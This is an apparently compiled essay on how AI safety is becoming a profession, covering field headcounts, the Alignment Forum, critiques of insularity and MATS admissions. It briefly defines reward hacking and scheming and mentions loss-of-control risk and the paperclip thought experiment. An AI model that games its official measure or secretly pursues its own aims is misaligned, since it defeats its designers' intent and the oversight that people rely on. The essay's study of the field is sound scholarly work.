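# The professionalisation of AI safety: training, venues, credentials and the place of critics

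## What does it mean for AI safety to become a profession?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Technical researchers test systems for dangerous abilities, study the computations inside them (interpretability) and work on alignment. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) defines alignment as keeping the objectives and behaviour of highly capable systems acceptably compatible with human values, even under worst-case conditions. People in policy work on standards, laws and the internal rules of AI companies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international list of what the field should study, begins with assessing risks, including the risk that people lose control of a system, and then covers the specification, design and verification of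 trustworthy systems.

AI safety took shape as a field from the mid-2010s, as organisations began to put AI to practical use. A neighbouring community, AI ethics, formed in the same years and deals mainly with present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and labour abuse. It gathered around principles such as fairness, transparency and accountability (*Studying People to Study AI*, 2026) and around its own conferences, notably the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT).

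AI safety began as a loose community of forum writers, philanthropic grantees and a few academics. It now has salaried posts, competitive fellowships, conferences and an association. Sociologists call it professionalisation when an occupation gains full-time posts, training routes, recognised venues, credentials and sometimes legal standing.

### Four ideas from sociology

Sociologists have long disagreed about what professions are for. Wilensky (1980) described the two camps in *This Week's Citation Classic*, a short look back at his best-known article. Talcott Parsons saw professional practice as based on technical knowledge and an ideal of service. C. Wright Mills and other critics thought professional knowledge was often mystification that protected a monopoly. Wilensky accepted neither view. Four concepts make this disagreement easier to study.

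Closure happens when the people inside an occupation set the criteria for posts and standing and keep out those who do not meet them. Magali Sarfatti Larson's classic account, *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977), describes how reformers in England and the United States tied certified education to protected positions in the market. In medicine, ordinary physicians and homeopaths fought fiercely over patients, and Larson (2018) points out in *Professions Today* that the physicians did not win through demonstrably better knowledge. They had a favourable market, in which clients were unorganised individuals and hospitals gave physicians a common base. This let them build a well-protected position once they had accepted bacteriology and had results to show.

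Andrew Abbott's work on professions centres on jurisdiction, an occupation's accepted claim to be the one that handles a given kind of problem. Abbott held that professions develop in competition with each other, so studying one alone misses most of what happens. Architects, for example, spend much of their collective effort defending their jurisdiction against engineers and interior designers, and in many countries construction documents need a licensed professional's signature.

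Boundary work is argument over what counts as proper work in a field and who counts as a member. Thomas Gieryn introduced the term to describe how scientists separate science from other things, and it also applies to AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that any research project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. Many researchers would say they agree, but the two philosophers argue that in practice the field often treats work on algorithmic bias, misinformation or privacy as marginal and reserves the name for work on catastrophic risks from future systems. Their evidence is their reading of how researchers and organisations talk, not a survey. They also argue that the boundary affects whom the public and politicians regard as experts, and that its effects grow once journals, conferences and funding bodies build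 it into their structure.

Karin Knorr Cetina uses the term "epistemic culture" for the set of shared practices by which a community decides what it knows. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues, applies this idea to trace how the concepts of effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good), existential risk and AI safety brought several communities together. It identifies four mechanisms that then developed and spread those concepts: online community-building through forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Only research papers are a standard academic channel, so a newcomer with a doctorate may still not know how the community settles a question.

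### How far along is the field?

Wilensky (1964), in *The Professionalization of Everyone?*, examined the history of eighteen occupations and found that the established professions had typically developed in the same sequence. People begin to do the work full time, a training school opens, practitioners form an association, and they campaign for a law that protects their territory, usually by requiring a licence. A formal code of ethics comes last. Wilensky did not expect many occupations to complete the sequence. The sequence still serves as a yardstick, though Larson notes that it fits England and America better than continental Europe, where the state often took the initiative and ran the examinations itself.

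AI safety has completed one step towards becoming a profession, in that people now work on it full time. The usual source for their numbers is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. McAleese estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents in September 2025, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance or advocacy. His earlier estimate for 2022 was 400, including 300 in technical work. For the 2025 estimate, he searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then used their websites to estimate how many people at each worked on safety. He found 70 technical organisations (68 of them still active, with 620 full-time equivalents) and 45 non-technical ones with 489. An exponential curve fitted the technical data best, with growth of 21% a year in staff and 24% in organisations. A straight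 line fitted the non-technical data well from 2010 to 2025, though growth sped up around 2023.

These numbers are often repeated, but they are rough. One commenter objected that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations and missed many others, especially in universities, who do the same work without the label. McAleese agreed that his figure was a proxy. The list credits the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence with 25 people, but a researcher there thought perhaps a quarter of the centre's work belonged on it. The technical table also lists Apart Research twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other.

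Some of the apparent fivefold growth on the policy side probably comes from wider counting. Going by the table's founding dates, organisations that already existed in 2022 account for about 290 of the 489 non-technical positions, but the 2022 estimate for that whole side of the field was 100. Either those organisations roughly tripled in size in three years or the earlier count missed many of their staff. The list also includes the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which many people would place nearer to AI ethics, so even the headcount depends on where one draws the boundary of the field. The field has clearly grown a lot (the number of researchers who use the "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar rose from 45 to over 300 between the two posts), but nobody appears to have repeated the count since.

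Training in AI safety is only partly professionalised. Fellowships and short courses do much of what professional schools do in other fields, but there is no common degree or examination.

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI grew out of a steering committee that the computer scientist Stuart Russell chaired from May 2024. It became a legal entity that November and held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. According to CDAC Network, a humanitarian organisation that has joined as an affiliate, it has more than 2,000 members. That is nearly twice McAleese's estimate of everyone who works in AI safety full time, which suggests that its membership extends beyond the occupation. It also spans AI safety and AI ethics. Its council includes Margaret Mitchell and Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face, and the University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI is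 an affiliate. Unlike a medical association, which represents people with the same training, it represents a cause, so AI safety has only partly completed the step of forming a professional association.

AI safety has no licence, so anyone may call themselves an AI safety researcher. The closest thing to legal protection is the emerging set of rules on who may audit AI companies. The history of privacy work shows how quickly that could change. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the privacy field was already growing steadily when regulators began to require organisations to appoint qualified people, and demand then rose faster than anyone had prepared for.

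No code of ethics covers AI safety as a whole. AAAI's *Code of Professional Ethics and Conduct* binds all members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, whatever their specialism. Some of its provisions bear directly on safety. Members should report signs of risk, as whistleblowers if necessary, and a system whose future risks nobody can reliably predict should be reassessed frequently or kept out of use. The Cape Institute for Safe AI, a South African non-profit, has a *Code of Conduct*, updated in September 2026, for people who take part in its own courses and events. Navaie has proposed a code of eight principles for safety research, with a scoring rubric that journals, funders and laboratories could apply, but it governs evidence more than conduct.

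Wilensky's argument suggests that whether AI safety professionalises further depends partly on the kind of knowledge that supports its claim to exclusive expertise. Lay people feel they already know the subject if that knowledge is too general, and others can reduce it to a routine if it is too narrow. The strongest base combines book learning with judgement that people pick up under supervision. Interpretability research plausibly has that combination, but "preventing harm from AI" as a whole does not, since it extends to labour law and election policy. The broad definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour would therefore admit more kinds of expert and make it harder for any single occupation to claim exclusive expertise in the subject.

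Larson points to a different obstacle when she compares medicine with engineering. Nineteenth-century engineers had at least as good a claim to scientific knowledge as doctors, but they worked for large and powerful employers, which held back their efforts to organise as a profession. Safety researchers at the companies that build the most capable models are in much the same position.

### Three kinds of critic

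People who criticise AI safety want quite different things from it, and a new standard or credential will not affect them all alike.

Dissenters inside the field accept that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm but object to how their colleagues try to prevent it. In this spirit, Navaie coded ten alignment papers for good research practice. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its central claim. With only ten papers and a single coder, Navaie calculates that the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28%, so the result shows only that independent checking is uncommon. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* criticises the field's institutions, arguing that researchers who worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world and, in leaving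 behind academia's drawbacks, may have lost some of its strengths. Critics of this kind often have the jobs and contacts that matter in the field, but they can lose their standing.

AI ethics researchers have credentials from a different community. They usually object to AI safety's priorities, having put fairness, accountability and the immediate social effects of algorithms first. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) finds this division in the academic literature and proposes shared research programmes and venues to close it. Relations between the two communities vary from person to person. *Studying People to Study AI* cites a typology by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh with four forms of engagement: radical confrontation, disengagement, compartmentalised coexistence and critical bridging. A conference that invites ethics papers may attract researchers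 interested in bridging but not those who have disengaged.

Some academics and commentators doubt the extreme risks, or doubt that the field has good grounds for its alarm. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces the fear of machine dominance to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener and treats it as a product of how people conceive of AI, separately from how they use the models. The notes to a podcast episode, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, summarise a harsher view, that the community sustains itself by reproducing its own urgency, much of which rests on American hostility to China. In Abbott's terms, these critics dispute the jurisdiction, since they do not think a profession should own the problem as the field describes it. It is hard to see which credential could qualify someone to make that argument from within the profession.

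### Two rival expectations

Some expect formal standards to let outsiders into the field on known terms. In a small community, entry depends largely on who you know, and people who are turned away may never learn why. With written criteria, applicants can see what they need to do and can challenge requirements that are unfair. IAPP makes this case for AI governance, where it wants a common body of knowledge, recognised certificates and achievable routes in for people from privacy, cybersecurity and risk management. As a professional association, it has an interest in that conclusion. Navaie offers a more disinterested version, which applies the standard to the research record so that outside reviewers and affected communities can inspect and contest safety claims. If they are right, critics who meet the published criteria should get posts and publications whatever they conclude.

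The other expectation is that standards let insiders decide who may object. Larson uses Pierre Bourdieu's term doxa for a field's unstated agreement about which questions to ask and which to leave alone. Through training, practitioners absorb this agreement and learn how to debate and what they may challenge. Anyone who asks something else can be dismissed as unqualified without being refuted. On this view, recruits from many backgrounds would end up with similar premises, and practitioners would consider objections to their methods but not to those premises.

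Admission figures alone cannot show whether professional standards exclude critics. A fellowship might admit people from twenty disciplines but choose those who already agree with its organisers. Nor does the absence of critics prove that anyone shut them out, since some have chosen to stay away. It is more informative to compare how a critic fares under a standard with how the same critic, making the same argument, would have fared before it existed. The answer may differ from one critic to the next. A strict rule on independent replication would help a dissenter who thinks a paper's evidence is weak, but not one who thinks the paper asks the wrong question.

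## Why did AI safety grow up outside universities, and what followed from that?

Research on alignment began outside universities, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000. According to Transformer, many of today's most prominent researchers say that his writings, including his Harry Potter fan fiction, helped them decide to join the field. Yudkowsky also founded LessWrong, a web forum devoted to rationality. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of how discussion of AI risk has changed, describes the forum as a primary hub of that discussion for more than a decade.

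A few academics took up the subject early. In 2003 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published the paperclip maximiser thought experiment, about a superintelligent machine that destroys everything people value because its only goal is to make paperclips. Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at Berkeley in 2016. In the same year, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned the philosophers' worries into five technical problems that machine learning researchers could work on, as *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* recounts. One was reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its official measure without doing what its designers wanted.

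Most academics remained unconvinced. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently they dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Sceptical academics also had little to read on the subject. The preface to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that no technical research agenda known to its authors discussed existential risk from AI at length, and that much of the thinking about it was still informal. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) reports that the field had no conference of its own, although the large machine learning conferences now regularly held workshops on AI safety.

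Money and equipment also led people to work outside universities. Federal agencies in the United States had little interest in alignment research, so organisations turned to donors who worried about advanced AI, many of them connected with effective altruism. The best known, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to non-profits, universities and individual researchers. In the early 2010s DeepMind could offer more resources and prestige than a university, and Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembers that it still had room for research with no commercial use. By 2025, training a leading model took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Universities had at first ignored the problem, and could not afford to build such models by the time they became interested.

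### Why a forum and not a journal?

The team behind LessWrong launched the AI Alignment Forum in October 2018. It replaced an older site that served a single theoretical approach, agent foundations. Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, described it as a new hub for technical research and said one of its core goals was to make it easier for newcomers to start.

At the launch, the founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested in a journal or conference. They now expected an online forum to provide much faster and more comprehensive peer review, and so to help the field form good standards and methods. They estimated that only 50 to 100 people worked in the field, scattered across companies, universities and non-profits. OpenAI and DeepMind had blogs for their own research, but there was no site where all these people could discuss each other's work.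 A journal for so few would have had much the same people as authors, reviewers and readers.

Members can post and comment directly on the Forum, and everything they write there also appears on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can reply. Members can promote an outsider's post or comment from LessWrong to the Forum if they think it is good enough. The Forum started with 50 to 100 members, and the founders did not expect to add many more quickly. They planned to let one moderator at each of CHAI, DeepMind, OpenAI and MIRI invite people.

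In some ways this is more open than a journal. A student with no affiliation could comment on a leading researcher's latest idea, and the founders recommended this as one of the best ways to start. The format also suits arguments that journals seldom print. Before the launch, the founders asked 34 people invited to the trial version to rate from 1 to 5 how often they wanted to see various kinds of post. Informal discussion of research methods and background assumptions scored 4.1, almost as high as new theoretical work (4.4) or new work in machine learning (4.2).

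Entry to the inner circle, however, depends on existing members' opinion. Transformer reports that authors must gain "significant trust" from them, for example by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong, and that a job in alignment is not enough. The rule rewards work over titles, which fits the scientific norm that the sociologist Robert Merton called universalism and that Navaie sums up as "method over authority". But the members decide which work is good, so someone who rejects their assumptions may find it harder to get in than someone without a degree.

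The founders were right that forum review would be faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months. The founders' claim that forum review would also be more comprehensive has held up less well. In *An Alignment Journal*, the people who founded a new specialist journal complain that all but the most popular work often lacks deep expert review.

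Krueger's experience suggests that review quality was not the main reason people stayed on the forums. In a 2023 LessWrong post, he listed the reasons researchers outside academia usually gave him for not publishing in machine learning venues. They already worked with the people they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write that kind of paper, and they were busy with other things and nobody wanted to write one. None of these reasons is that forums review work better. They fit a small group that has found its audience and has little reason to look for another. Staying on the forums also had a drawback. Krueger warned that some claims on LessWrong led established academics to regard its users as overconfident beginners.

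### How the community spreads its ideas

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, examines the larger system to which the forums belong. It appeared in First Monday's 2024 special issue *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, edited by Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she had often met the AI safety community at AI events as a graduate student at Berkeley. It was close-knit and well placed to have influence, but not mainstream. When Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, began to fund it heavily through the FTX Future Fund in 2022, she wanted to know what effect the money would have. His exchange went bankrupt and the fund dissolved, but the community kept growing.

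*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* examines how social, intellectual and organisational practices develop and maintain the AI safety community. Ahmed and her colleagues treat several overlapping groups as one "epistemic community" with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge.

Effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism are closely connected ideas. Effective altruists at first concentrated on causes such as malaria nets, deworming and kidney donation. An existential risk is one that could wipe out humanity or drastically curtail its future. For people who accept longtermism, the view that the long-run future matters enormously morally, reducing such a risk can outweigh almost any other good deed. If advanced AI is the largest of these risks, then on this view AI safety is one of the most valuable careers a person can choose.

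Online community-building, one of the four mechanisms that spread these ideas, includes LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the career advice of the non-profit 80,000 Hours. Ahmed and her colleagues illustrate its effect with an imaginary computer science student who wants to use her skills ethically. She joins a student group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and follows the forums. She then takes a job building language models at a technology company and, in her spare time, reads papers posted on the forums about making the models safer.

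Forecasting gives people numbers to argue about. The Future Fund published a probability of 15% that loss of control of artificial general intelligence (AGI) would lead humanity to go extinct or drastically curtail its potential, assuming that someone developed AGI by 2070. It put the chance of AGI at 20% by 2043 and 60% by 2100. The Alignment Forum's founders also asked survey respondents to predict how often they would post, and promised to report a year later on how accurate those predictions had been.

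Research papers spread the ideas to people who never visit the forums. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, for example, describes problems such as reward hacking, which a researcher could work on without holding any view about human extinction.

Prize competitions pay people to join the debate about AI risk. The Future Fund offered $500,000 to anyone whose published analysis moved its 15% estimate of that risk down to 7% or up to 35%, and set similar thresholds for its other forecasts. Entrants could publish anywhere, but the rules listed the Effective Altruism Forum, the Alignment Forum and LessWrong first. A sceptic could have won by showing that the risk was small, but would have had to argue in probabilities and persuade the fund. Someone who thought that nobody could meaningfully estimate the probability of human extinction had no obvious way to enter.

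This account explains well how a small group gained influence in companies, universities and government, since its members took their ideas with them when they changed jobs. It is weaker evidence of what any one of them believes, because a forum post shows what its author chose to argue to that audience and a grant shows what the funder wanted. Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors used Future Fund money to buy time away from teaching and saw it as just another grant. She also kept meeting people who liked the community but did not agree with all its ideas. Émile Torres, a critic who wrote another paper in the special issue, has contacts at DeepMind who reject the worldview that Torres believes gave rise to the company.

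Interviews show individual judgement more directly. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts how they expected advanced AI to turn out and what mistakes the community had made, and told them to give their own views rather than defer to others. The experts disagreed more than an outsider might expect. Seventeen people cannot represent the field, and they spoke between March 2023 and February 2024, when it was smaller. But their answers are a reason not to assume that members of an epistemic community share the same opinions because they read the same forums. Ahmed's group seems to have seen the need for this kind of evidence, since a seminar notice from Princeton CITP pairs the research on epistemic culture with a second project on how people in alignment work.

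The special issue's review process was also insular. Burrell told Hendrix that she had gathered papers about power in AI that were struggling to find a publisher, and that the contributors reviewed each other's work. According to Metcalf, earlier reviewers had objected that the papers named power or seemed too negative about the computing community, so the editors wanted a "supportive" process. The editors may well have been right about those reviewers. Still, their solution closely resembles that of AI safety researchers, who, when academia showed no interest in them, found a venue where the reviewers already took the subject seriously.

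### A space between fields

Ahmed and her colleagues describe one coherent community whose ideas spread outwards. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a three-study paper for the American Sociological Association's August 2026 meeting, instead presents AI safety as a "space between fields", where universities, AI companies, non-profits and governments meet.

One study examines how selected technical experiments make speculative dangers tangible. Nobody can observe a rogue superintelligence, so researchers look for behavioural signatures of the danger, build small-scale versions of it (microcosms), prove that a worrying behaviour can occur at all, or put a system under stress to see whether it fails. Another study maps collaborations on a set of AI safety publications and finds that individual researchers with hybrid credentials connect academia with the for-profit sector. The remaining study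 uses job advertisements to examine how organisations describe themselves and the candidates they want when nobody has settled what the work consists of.

Paul Christiano's career shows how people move between companies, non-profits and government. He worked at OpenAI, then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. METR, which tests the most capable models, began as a project at his non-profit.

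AI safety grew up outside universities, and much of its work happens outside them. But if the people who link the field's different parts have standing in both academia and industry, as the finding about hybrid credentials suggests, then academic credentials still matter. The researchers chose which publications to map with a purpose in mind, so the map can show that such people link parts of the field but not how much of the field depends on them.

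*A World in which AI Evaluates AI* treats AI safety's lack of a standard qualification or an agreed task as useful, whereas by Wilensky's criteria it means the field is not yet fully a profession. The paper compares AI safety to a trading zone, where groups with different aims can exchange what they have without first agreeing on what it means. A company may want credibility from the exchange, while a university researcher wants access to a model. A licence or a standard degree could make such exchanges harder, because it would force the parties to settle what counts as AI safety expertise.

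The two accounts imply different things for critics. If a single community carries its assumptions into every institution, someone who disputes them will meet the same resistance everywhere, whereas in a trading zone a critic needs only something that one of the parties wants. Choosing between the accounts requires knowing whether people with hybrid credentials share the same premises, which a map of their collaborations cannot show.

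### The argument against insularity

The journalist Celia Ford, writing in Transformer, thinks the field's closeness has become a liability. She starts with the move out of universities, which lack the money, model access and speed that the work now requires. Companies have all three, but since about 2022 they have restricted what their researchers may publish. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who read drafts mainly for how they would look. Non-profits don't face that pressure, but they depend on a tight circle of donors close to effective altruism and recruit from the same few organisations. In the Bay Area and London, many of the people involved also live together, date and share offices.

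Ford then argues that these ties affect what people believe. The field trains its own recruits and publishes on its own forums, so friends and colleagues do much of the checking. Groupthink can pass for truth, and researchers crowd into a few topics. One example is mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to the topic rediscover existing methods. Ford also cites a paper that compares studies of scheming (AI systems secretly pursuing their own aims) with the ape language research of 50 years ago, in which researchers saw what they hoped to see. She concludes that the field's ideas do not get the scrutiny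 they deserve, and that by leaving academia, the field gave up some of the public's trust in scientists.

Several readers objected to the critique in the comments on Transformer's site. One said that most fellows of MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, publish at a main conference. The same reader said that the teams behind *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, who disagree about how fast AI will change the world, had collaborated closely, and doubted that the criticism applied to governance research. Another said the critique was a few years out of date because programmes no longer recruit mainly among effective altruists and rationalists. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses, now pays for advertisements on LinkedIn. A third argued that any fast-moving field has to be insular to be excellent, and dismissed academic review as hugely wasteful. These are individuals'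 assertions, mostly without figures, but some of them weaken the critique.

The premise about universities was true in the past but is less true now. The first of these readers mentioned that the UK government's AI Security Institute had offered a £15 million grant programme, part of a push to involve traditional academics, and could fund only half the projects it wanted to. This suggests many academics now want to do this work. AI safety's haste is not unusual either. According to Transformer itself, machine learning researchers of all kinds put their papers online before review, and people have usually seen the important ones by the time of a conference.

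The reply about MATS weakens the claim that the field avoids outside review, though the same reader said that the fellows who do not publish are those whose research does not interest academics. If so, the work that least interests academics gets the least academic scrutiny, which is close to what Ford fears. Conference acceptance is also a modest test, because reviewers rarely repeat a paper's experiments. Navaie's pilot suggests that few alignment papers cite an independent check.

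Nobody in the comments seriously challenged the premise about funding, which is the best supported of the premises. The British grant programme is worth roughly a tenth of what Coefficient Giving has spent since January 2024. One commenter who agreed with Ford advised researchers who wanted to think independently to combine several sources of income, even paid work unrelated to their research. But dependence on a funder does not always silence people. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, so it helped pay for an article that criticises its own influence.

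The evidence on company censorship comes from former employees of one company, and nobody disputed it. Such censorship is a serious problem, but insularity does not cause it. A communications team worried about the share price would hold back an unflattering paper just as readily if its author came from a university and had no ties to the field.

Groupthink is harder to establish. Ford shows that people in AI safety are close to each other, but not that they are more prone to error than other specialists, and one commenter reasonably asked how academia would fare in a fair comparison. Her own examples can be read both ways. Hendrycks, a prominent insider, publicly attacked a fashionable topic. Google DeepMind announced that it was pulling back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work in the week the article appeared, so a popular idea can lose support. But a commenter who runs an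 AI safety programme agreed that the community spends too little time rigorously checking its reasoning and assumptions. People can argue fiercely about which research will reduce the risk without questioning the reasons for believing in that risk.

The claim about public trust has the least evidence. Ford cites a Pew Research Center survey in which the vast majority of American adults were confident that scientists would act in the public's best interests, though that survey was about scientists in general. Krueger and Saphra can vouch for distrust among academics, but finding out whether the public shares it would require a survey about AI safety researchers.

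## How do people get into AI safety, and what do the programmes select for?

When the Alignment Forum opened in 2018, its founders advised newcomers to start by commenting on other people's research. Newcomers can now apply to organised programmes instead, and competition for places is intense. The largest well-documented programme is MATS, which offers mentoring. Its advice to applicants lists 19 other programmes, along with courses, funders and job boards.

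### The routes in

Introductory courses require the least from newcomers. BlueDot Impact's AI Safety Fundamentals is for beginners and people from other disciplines who want an overview. ARENA offers a curriculum in machine learning engineering that people can also study on their own.

Part-time projects demand more. SPAR matches applicants with mentors for remote research alongside a job or degree. It pays no stipend, which makes it easier to expand. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, said in late 2025 that SPAR's latest round had accepted about 300 people, three times as many as MATS. Even so, places aren't easy to get. SPAR's *Advice for applying* mentions one project that drew 249 applications in autumn 2025, and warns that mentors often want a specific skill and may reject a brilliant applicant who lacks it.

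Full-time fellowships pay people to do research for a few months. Some, such as the Horizon Fellowship and the GovAI Fellowship, specialise in governance. AI companies have begun to run their own fellowships, such as OpenAI's safety fellowship. They also supply mentors to MATS, a non-profit programme, so a fellow there may spend the whole time on a company team's research agenda.

A doctorate is the slowest route into AI safety and the one most like the usual route into other sciences. Naomi Saphra told Transformer that AI safety is now a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, which have no shortage of students. Many people combine the routes, since MATS also takes doctoral students and recent graduates.

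Kidd argues on the Effective Altruism Forum that a researcher takes a long time to train and often needs an apprenticeship, because some of the knowledge is hard to write down and only a small group of mentors can pass it on. This resembles the mix of book learning and supervised judgement that Wilensky thought gave a profession its strongest base. Relying on so few mentors also gives them a great deal of say over who joins the field.

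### One applicant's way into MATS

*My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026), a post on LessWrong, describes how one person got into the Autumn 2026 programme. The applicant had just finished a degree in mathematics and computer science at the University of Virginia and had a place on a master's course at Carnegie Mellon. Their CV listed no machine learning experience, but it included a published mathematics paper, co-written with a well-known figure in the field, and an internship at a well-known technology company.

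The first form took about two hours and required a CV, two essays about past work and views on AI safety, and contact details for referees. A week later the applicant reached the second stage, and had about another week to take two tests and apply to individual streams, each made up of one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. The coding test mostly involved evaluating a language model's output. The applicant scored 435 out of 600, which seemed to be near the bottom of the range, judging by scores others had posted on Reddit. In the second test, the applicant had to propose hypotheses about a fictional scenario and decide which to pursue first.

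The stream applications took another 20 to 25 hours. The applicant wrote about 4,500 words in answer to 14 questions for nine streams. Most of the questions were about research they would like to do. Eight streams rejected them. The ninth, run by OpenAI's safety team, held a 25-minute interview in which the applicant presented a paper they had received the day before. The stream made an offer within days, and the applicant gave up the master's course. OpenAI's safety fellowship and another fellowship, Astra, had already rejected them. Chance evidently plays a large part, as the applicant concludes, though people rejected by every stream seldom write such accounts.

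For the programme that starts in January 2027, MATS also sets a 20-minute reasoning test at the first stage, and the coding assessment takes three to five hours. Mentors then rank the applicants they want, applicants rank the streams, and a matching process combines the rankings. Each fellow receives a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 for computing, and free housing and food. According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, fellows that summer received a $15,000 stipend and half as much for computing, and about three-quarters of fellows continue with full funding for another 6 to 12 months.

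This support opens the programme to people who could not afford months of unpaid research. But the application itself is unpaid and took this applicant 35 to 40 hours, time that is much harder to find for someone with a full-time job or small children than for a student.

### How hard is it to get in?

In late 2025, Kidd gave the fullest public figures on MATS admissions in the comments under his LessWrong post *AI safety undervalues founders*. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first took open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. The 4.3% is out of everyone who submitted the first form. Among people who completed every stage, about 7% were accepted.

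MATS grew throughout this period, so the fall comes from a surge in applications. Its *Summer 2022* page lists 31 fellows and 7 mentors, and its *Summer 2026* page lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

A low acceptance rate is weak evidence of the quality of the people who get in. Oliver Habryka, who announced the Alignment Forum in 2018, objected that a more sought-after programme also attracts more people trying to look good on whatever it measures. If many of them mainly want a well-paid job at an AI company, MATS has to work harder to find the people it wants. Kidd replied that he had not offered the acceptance rate as proof of quality.

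MATS has also become more selective about mentors. It accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. *MATS mentor selection*, by Daniel Filan and Kidd, describes the system as a "chain of trust" in which MATS picks advisers, the advisers rate mentors, mentors choose fellows, and fellows often choose their projects. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors and together asked for 223 fellows, when MATS had room for 80. Twelve advisers from non-profits, company safety teams, policy think tanks and grantmakers rated the applicants out of 10. MATS generally accepted those with an average of 7 or more. It also accepted some between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research, partly because it suspected that its advisers had biases.

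For unconventional ideas, the selection of mentors may matter more than anything an applicant does, because applicants can only join the streams on offer. Interpretability researchers were the largest group of would-be mentors, but MATS accepted only 7 of the 24. It accepted 11 of the 18 who worked on oversight and control, which means supervising AI systems and limiting the damage they could do. MATS had chosen its advisers for their experience in the community concerned with existential risk from AI, so a would-be mentor from AI ethics would need high marks from people with different priorities.

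Filan and Kidd compared the use of anonymous advisers to anonymous peer review, in which reviewers can be frank without fear of reprisals. One commenter complained that statistics about the advisers gave outsiders too little to judge the system by. MATS later named ten of the twelve advisers, and the other two asked to stay anonymous.

### An unconfirmed analysis of 2,203 applications

*MATS fellow selection*, an unsigned analysis dated 10 May 2026, appears on a website without MATS branding. It covers five cohorts and concentrates on the 2,203 people who applied for summer 2026. MATS does not appear to have confirmed any of its statistics, so all of them are provisional. Its outline fits what MATS has published. Both it and *Apply to MATS 8.0* say that each mentor reviewed applications independently in that round. It has mentor ratings for 76 fellows from winter 2024–25, and Filan and Kidd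 counted 77. These facts were already public, so they make the analysis plausible but do not authenticate it. Its text also misreports its tables in several places, so the figures below come from the tables.

Summer 2026 was the first round with a central review. A language model screened the initial applications, and 90% passed. Language models then graded the remaining applicants against a rubric, which cut the field to 804. The streams reviewed these 804 and put 189 on their lists. In the end, 126 people received offers, or 5.7% of all applicants.

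For technical applicants, research skills made up half of the central score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. The rubric weighted research skills by relevance, counting research close to the streams' own in full, research in an adjacent area at 85% and research in a distant one at 60%. An excellent researcher from a distant subject was therefore at a disadvantage before any mentor read the application. Under the older system, an unusual candidate had many separate chances. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes an applicant who interviewed with 12 of the 40 mentors and received five offers.

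*How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the results by track. Applicants could choose several tracks, so the same person may be counted in more than one row, and an offer counted in one row may have come through another track.

| Track | Applied | Reached stream review | Ranked by a stream | Offered a place | Share offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical research | 1,683 | 638 | 147 | 107 | 6.4% |
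| Theory | 687 | 229 | 75 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 201 | 30 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 157 | 25 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 69 | 14 | 6 | 2.2% |

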